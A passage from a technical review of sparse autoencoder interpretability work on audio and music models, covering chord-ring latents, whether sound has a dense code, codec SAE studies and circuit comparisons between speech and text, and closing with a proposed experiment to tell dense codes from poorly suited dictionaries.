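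Supervised methods can target the musical properties that this study's filter tends to miss. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) trains probes on synthetic clips labeled with notes, chords, scales and tempo, then uses the resulting directions to steer the large version of MusicGen. Researchers have also used SAEs to steer ACE-Step, a music generator that uses diffusion instead of predicting tokens one at a time. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) suppressed concepts in ACE-Step more successfully by subtracting the vector that adds the concept than by using a separate vector built from latents chosen for its removal.

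### Twelve chords in a ring

An ordinary SAE might learn one latent for C major chords and another for C sharp major chords without showing that the second is the first moved up by a semitone, the smallest step on a piano. The same problem arises with GPT-2's weekdays, where seven separate latents don't show that the days are arranged in a circle. *From Isolated feature to Orbits* (Lin and Xia, 2026) recovers such relations by training several SAEs together.

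One study made three copies of each piece of music, pitched one semitone apart, and trained a separate SAE for each pitch shift. At every moment, all three SAEs had to use the same K latents, matched by index. If latent 7 in the first SAE learns to respond to C major chords, latent 7 in the second tends to learn C sharp major, because those chords occur at the same moments in its copy of the music.

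The next step compares decoder directions. Suppose the direction of latent 7 in the second SAE is closest to that of latent 301 in the first. Latent 301 is then probably the first SAE's latent for C sharp major, and so the successor of latent 7. Repeating this gives a chain of latents, each a semitone above the last. (The actual method uses the middle SAE as its reference and compares it with both neighbours.) Building the chain requires no labels, and once someone has identified one chord, the others can be named from their order.

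Lin and Xia applied this to MuQ and MusicFM, two models that represent music for tasks such as recognising chords but do not generate it. In both, they found rings of twelve latents for major chords and for minor chords. A ring closes after twelve steps if its latents ignore the octave, since the thirteenth chord has the same name as the first. The training does not require a closed ring, and latents that followed the melody formed a long open chain instead. Lin and Xia caution that shifting the music by twelfths of an octave may favour rings of twelve, and therefore the concepts of Western music.

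The rings recognised chords well. On Chinese pop songs, with the chord boundaries given, the rings from MuQ identified the chord's root note for 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 84.2 per cent for a supervised probe. The probe did better at identifying both the root and whether the chord was major or minor, with 81.5 per cent to the rings' 79.0. Latents from an ordinary SAE, which the team selected by comparing them with the probe, did about as well as the rings. Alignment is therefore useful for the order it reveals rather than for better chord detection. The results also depended partly on labels, because the team used a trained chord probe to choose which version of each SAE to keep.

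MuQ had another ring that nobody had reported. The ring's latents respond to the chord on the fourth note of the current key. In a piece in B flat major, for example, one of them is active on E flat chords and inactive on the others. This requires the model to represent the key as well as the chord. Lin and Xia did not find this ring in MusicFM, which received the same music, and this is good evidence that the ring reflects something about MuQ and not just the recordings.

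Lin and Xia found no such rings for the first or fifth notes of the key, which are at least as important in music theory. Linear probes could detect both, but less well than the fourth. They suggest that MuQ does not represent these two notes explicitly and that the probes compute them from chord information. They showed this is possible by estimating the key from the chord latents with a simple hand-written formula. But an SAE can miss a feature that the model has, so not finding rings is weaker evidence than finding them.

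MuQ and MusicFM are closer to w2v-BERT, which supplies AudioLM's semantic tokens, than to AudioLM's own transformers. Researchers could extend the method to those transformers by shifting the pitch of piano recordings and turning each copy into tokens. They would have to keep repeated semantic tokens, because removing them could make the same token position correspond to different moments of the music in different copies.

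## Whether sound decomposes as sparsely as text

SAEs rely on the assumption that only a few of a network's features are active at any one position. Text seems to fit this assumption, because most features are irrelevant to any given token, and digit templates fit it even better.

Sound differs from text in that many of its properties are present at once. A frame of speech nearly always has a pitch, a loudness and a timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute on the same note. It also comes from a particular speaker in a particular room. Most of these properties vary continuously. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, superposition appeared only when features were rarely active, so a network may be less likely to superpose the properties of sound than those of text.

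### What always-present properties cost

A few such properties do little harm, but many cause trouble. If a network stores pitch, loudness, brightness, vocal effort and echo along five perpendicular directions, an SAE with 50 active latents uses five of them for these properties at every frame, leaving 45 for everything else.

Even then, the reconstruction may look good. Suppose 100 independent properties are normally distributed, and the SAE has two latents for each, one for values above the average and one for values below. If it keeps only the 50 largest deviations at each frame, it still explains about 93 per cent of the variance. Yet each latent would be active on a quarter of all frames, which is hardly sparse. The activation frequency of individual latents is therefore a better test of density than explained variance.

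Continuous variation causes a separate problem. Suppose a network arranges pitch around a circle, with each pitch, including those between notes, at its own angle. A dictionary with 12 evenly spaced directions, one active at a time, leaves 2.3 per cent of the variance unexplained, and one with 24 leaves 0.6 per cent. The error keeps falling as directions are added, much as it did for the MNIST dictionaries whose error curves had no elbow, so there is no natural dictionary size. If each pitch also had its own circle of timbres in new directions, covering 12 pitches with 12 timbres each would take 144 latents.

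### Dense signal, dense code or wrong dictionary

Sound can be dense in several senses. One is that the signal has many properties at once, as most sound clearly does. But a network can discard much of the signal. AudioLM's semantic tokens, for example, lose most of the information about the speaker's voice.

The network's activations may be dense, meaning that they use many directions at nearly every position. In that case, no dictionary of rarely active directions can describe them well.

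Or the code may be simple in a way the dictionary cannot express. An ordinary SAE has fixed directions, so it would describe a circle of pitches clumsily. It also treats every frame separately, so it has to encode an unchanging voice again each time.

Poor sparse autoencoder (SAE) results on audio could come from a dense code or from the wrong dictionary. A dense signal is not enough to establish either explanation.

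### Dense latents in text models

Text also has properties that are always present, such as a token's position in its sentence and its part of speech. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found dense latents for both in Gemma 2 2B, where "dense" means active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

One experiment tested whether SAE training creates dense latents by accident. The subspace spanned by the dense latents of a layer 25 SAE was removed from the activations, and a new SAE trained on what remained learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents instead did not have this effect, and dense latents appeared again. The density therefore comes from the model's activations.

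Most of the densest latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent cannot be negative, so an SAE needs such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Gao and colleagues had seen opposite pairs in GPT-2 small and suspected that optimisation had failed, because the less dense latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. Their densest latent, active on about 40 per cent of tokens, was stronger towards the end of the context, while the second densest, active on about 35 per cent, was stronger towards the beginning.

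Text models therefore combine some dense directions with many sparse ones. Audio models may also combine the two, with a larger dense part, but no one has published results from the removal test on an audio model.

### SAEs on compressed audio

The clearest signs of a dense code come from networks that compress sound. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 latents on vectors from two neural codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and from the autoencoder of DiffRhythm, a music generator. Depending on the settings, 55 to 95 per cent of the latents were zero for EnCodec, 65 to 98 per cent for DiffRhythm and 99.3 to 99.9 per cent for WavTokenizer.

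In the sparsest EnCodec dictionary, 95 per cent of the 16,384 latents were zero, but that still left about 820 active. EnCodec's vectors have only 128 numbers, so a trivial dictionary with two latents per coordinate, one for each sign, would reconstruct them perfectly with 128 active latents. Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec and left it out of their study because the result was not sparse enough.

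Paek and colleagues suggest that WavTokenizer's tokens already separate the properties of sound. But WavTokenizer has a single codebook, so it has a finite number of quantised vectors, and a large dictionary could give each one its own latent. The resulting code would be extremely sparse without separating those properties.

The team then trained linear classifiers to predict pitch, loudness and timbre (measured as brightness) from the latents, using 66 classes for pitch and 20 for each of the others. Accuracy for pitch was 75 to 87 per cent at every level of sparsity. For loudness it was 56 to 63 per cent with EnCodec and 17 to 49 per cent with the other two, and for timbre it was 17 to 46 per cent across all three.

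These numbers may exaggerate how much easier pitch is to classify than loudness and brightness. Those two properties have no natural steps, yet a classifier gets no credit for choosing a neighbouring class. The SAEs also rescaled their latents to a standard overall size, which may have removed some information about loudness. The paper gives no accuracies for classifiers on the original vectors, so it does not show whether the SAE made any property easier to classify.

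The classifiers' weights did work as controls in the team's example. Adding the weights for a high C to the latents of a choral recording moved its pitch towards that note and left loudness and timbre mostly unchanged. The team also followed DiffRhythm through the 32 steps in which it turns noise into music. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, and timbre settled next. Loudness was still changing at the end.

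### Which latents are active, and how strongly

In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by asking whether a speaker's accent affects which latents are active or only how strongly. If the same latents are active for every speaker and only their strengths differ, the code is dense with respect to accent.

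They averaged each codec's vectors over a recording of up to 30 seconds and trained TopK SAEs on the averages. A classifier then had to tell American from British speakers. One version saw only which latents were active, and another saw only the strengths, sorted from largest to smallest. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the two accents, for dictionaries ten times as wide as the codec's vectors:

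| Codec | Active latents | Original vector | All latent values | Which latents | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (6 kbit/s) | 7 | 80 | 60 | 41 | 55 |
| DAC | 52 | 80 | 76 | 70 | 75 |
| Mimi | 26 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 64 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 52 | 92 | 87 | 86 | 69 |

Always answering "American" would score 41, so knowing which EnCodec latents were active did not help identify accent. But EnCodec's SAE had only seven active latents, because the team set the number at 5 per cent of the vector's width. They acknowledge that this may put EnCodec at a disadvantage.

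DAC and SpeechTokenizer are easier to compare, since both have 1,024 dimensions and 52 active latents. The strengths alone did almost as well as the full latents in DAC, while in SpeechTokenizer it was enough to know which latents were active to do almost as well. SpeechTokenizer, like Mimi, was also trained to imitate a speech model, while DAC and EnCodec were trained mainly to preserve the sound itself. This is good evidence that the training objective affects the form of the code.

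EnCodec's vectors also seem harder to describe sparsely when the codec has to keep more of the signal. With seven active latents, its accent score fell by 7 to 10 points at 1.5 kilobits per second and by 16 to 23 points at 12 kilobits per second, although the original vectors were about equally informative at both rates.

These results are averaged over time, so they are limited evidence about single frames. A sound that occurs in only 2 per cent of frames still appears in almost every 30-second average, so averaging can make a sparse code look dense.

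Mariotte and colleagues (2025) obtained more favourable results in *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, though the same caution applies. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on time-averaged vectors from HuBERT and three other audio models, using recordings of professional singers. For AST, a model that classifies sounds from their spectrograms, the latents predicted singing technique about as accurately as the original vectors did, at roughly 82 per cent, as long as at least about 100 were active. With 20 active, accuracy dropped sharply.

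They also found that sparser dictionaries needed fewer latents to predict a vocal property such as pitch, and that properties with more varied values needed more latents. This fits the expectation that an SAE would divide continuous properties among latents.

### An audit of seven encoders

Audio encoders differ greatly in how widely they spread information. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on seven frozen encoders. In CLAP-HTSAT, which learned to match sounds with written descriptions, about eight latents on average held the evidence for a label. Speech encoders spread it over larger and more polysemantic groups of latents.

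The study's transcoders predicted one layer's representation from the previous layer's with an R² (share of variance explained) of up to 0.998. But in Whisper small, none of the resulting routes between layers was specific to a single class of sound. Across all layer transitions, the correlation between explained variance and this specificity was only 0.123.

A score of 0.998 is less impressive between neighbouring layers than it would be elsewhere, because a residual stream carries most of its content forward unchanged. The absence of class-specific routes doesn't prove that Whisper's code is dense. Whisper learned to transcribe, so its features may correspond to phonemes or parts of words, which don't match the classes in the test. CLAP-HTSAT was trained to recognise the things people name in descriptions, which are much closer to class labels.

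In the same study, adding noise and other distortions to the recordings barely changed the direction of Whisper small's overall vectors, but the latents its classifier relied on stopped activating, and its score fell more than any other encoder's. A small change in the activation can evidently push many latents below their activation threshold. This could happen with a dense code or with a dictionary that divides a continuous property too finely.

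### Larger circuits for speech

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared text and speech within two language models that accept both, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. The models received a statement, for example that someone had married three times, and then chose between two answers to a question about it.

The team used gradients to estimate how much each attention head and MLP neuron contributed to the answer. They kept the most important components and replaced the activations of the rest with activations from a contradictory statement, such as that the person had married twice. The kept components form a faithful circuit if the model still behaves as before. A faithfulness of 0.8 required 20 per cent of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10 per cent in Ultravox. Speech circuits were generally less faithful than text circuits of the same size.

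Cho and colleagues conclude that the models process audio in a more distributed way than text. That seems right for heads and neurons, but it doesn't show that more features are active at once. A single sparse feature can spread over many neurons, as the Arabic latent did over 27. Speech also requires more processing, because the model has to recognise words that text supplies directly, and do so across more positions.

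Most of the difference was at the positions that hold the statement. In Qwen2-Audio, the speech and text circuits shared almost no components there. At the question and answer positions, the circuits overlapped heavily in both models, and the team could swap one circuit's components for the other's with little loss. By that stage the models seem to handle a spoken fact much like a written one, so any extra density probably comes from the earlier processing of the sound.

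### One property at a time

McCallum and Grierson (2026), in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, trained three versions of RAVE, a network that compresses and regenerates sound, on strings, drums and vocals. They fed the networks pure tones that differed only in pitch, pulses that differed only in tempo, and real music. They then tried to predict each property from the activations of each decoder layer.

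For the artificial sounds, linear probes predicted pitch and tempo almost perfectly. Real music was harder, and small neural networks did better than linear probes:

| Property of real music | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Tempo | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Brightness | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Spread of frequencies | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Changing only the pitch of a sound may move the network's activations along a simple path, but that path may depend on timbre and loudness. A dictionary of fixed directions would then need separate latents for many combinations of these properties, even if the network represented them compactly.

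The probes may exaggerate this effect. A layer has about 360 neurons on average, and each probe trained on only 400 sounds, so the linear probes could easily overfit. Training for the nonlinear probes stopped when performance on separate data no longer improved, which guards against overfitting. Pitch and tempo labels are also less certain for real recordings than for artificial ones. EnCodec's decoder showed the same general pattern, with a smaller advantage for nonlinear probes on most properties.

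On real music, 73 per cent of RAVE's neurons tracked at least three of the four properties better than chance. This shows that the neurons are polysemantic, but they would also be polysemantic if they represented sparse features in superposition. The correlations were weak, averaging 0.20 for pitch, and brightness and frequency spread tend to rise together in music anyway.

### Training objective or type of input

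The evidence does not suggest that sound itself prevents sparse decomposition. If sound were the obstacle, every network that processes it should be similarly hard to decompose. But SpeechTokenizer and DAC organise accent differently, and CLAP-HTSAT concentrates information that speech encoders spread out. Aparin and colleagues' dictionaries for HuBERT and Whisper also shared almost no latents.

The activations of some networks that generate speech tokens are no harder to reconstruct than those of text models. With only 32 active latents, Du and colleagues' SAE on IndexTTS2 had a normalised error of 0.129 and no dead latents. But their clips used a small set of texts and voices, which makes the task much easier than reconstructing GPT-2's activations on ordinary web pages.

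In CosyVoice3, which processes both speech and text, speech positions were harder to reconstruct than text positions in layer 20 but slightly easier in layer 4, where explained variance was 0.992 for speech and 0.986 for text. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* attributes the general difficulty with speech to the larger and less predictable vocabulary of speech tokens. The layer 4 result suggests that how the network processes the tokens also matters.

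The training objective therefore seems to matter at least as much as the type of input, and codecs are the networks most likely to have a dense code. A codec must preserve pitch, loudness, voice and room acoustics to reconstruct the sound, while a recogniser can discard whatever doesn't help it find the words. However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the networks also differ in architecture, size and training data.

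### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive test would use the same sounds with two encoders and more than one type of dictionary. Researchers could synthesise sentences, varying one, two or all of voice, pitch, loudness and room. The encoders would share an architecture and training recordings, but one would learn to rebuild the waveform and the other to transcribe it. For each encoder, the researchers would measure how many latents per frame an SAE needs to preserve that encoder's performance on its own task.

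If the number rises as more properties vary in the rebuilding encoder but not in the transcribing one, the signal is dense but a network's code for it need not be. If it rises in both, Sun and colleagues' removal test can show how much of each code is dense. A code with only a few dense directions should become sparse once those are removed, whereas a thoroughly dense code should keep producing new dense latents.

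The last step would be to fit a different dictionary to the same activations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a promising candidate, so far only for language models. Each latent keeps part of its earlier activation and has its own timescale. About 20 latents receive new activations at each token, and the reconstruction also uses what remains from earlier tokens. In a 30-second recording, an ordinary SAE on Whisper has to activate a latent for the speaker's voice up to 1,500 times, while a persistent SAE might activate it only once. If the persistent SAE needs far fewer new activations for the same accuracy, the ordinary dictionary was part of the problem.

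A more flexible dictionary could also reconstruct activations better without finding the right features, a problem Korznikov and colleagues saw in their synthetic test. To check for this, the researchers would need a control with planted features that last and vary as speech features do. They should measure how many planted features each dictionary recovers, as well as how accurately it reconstructs the activations.
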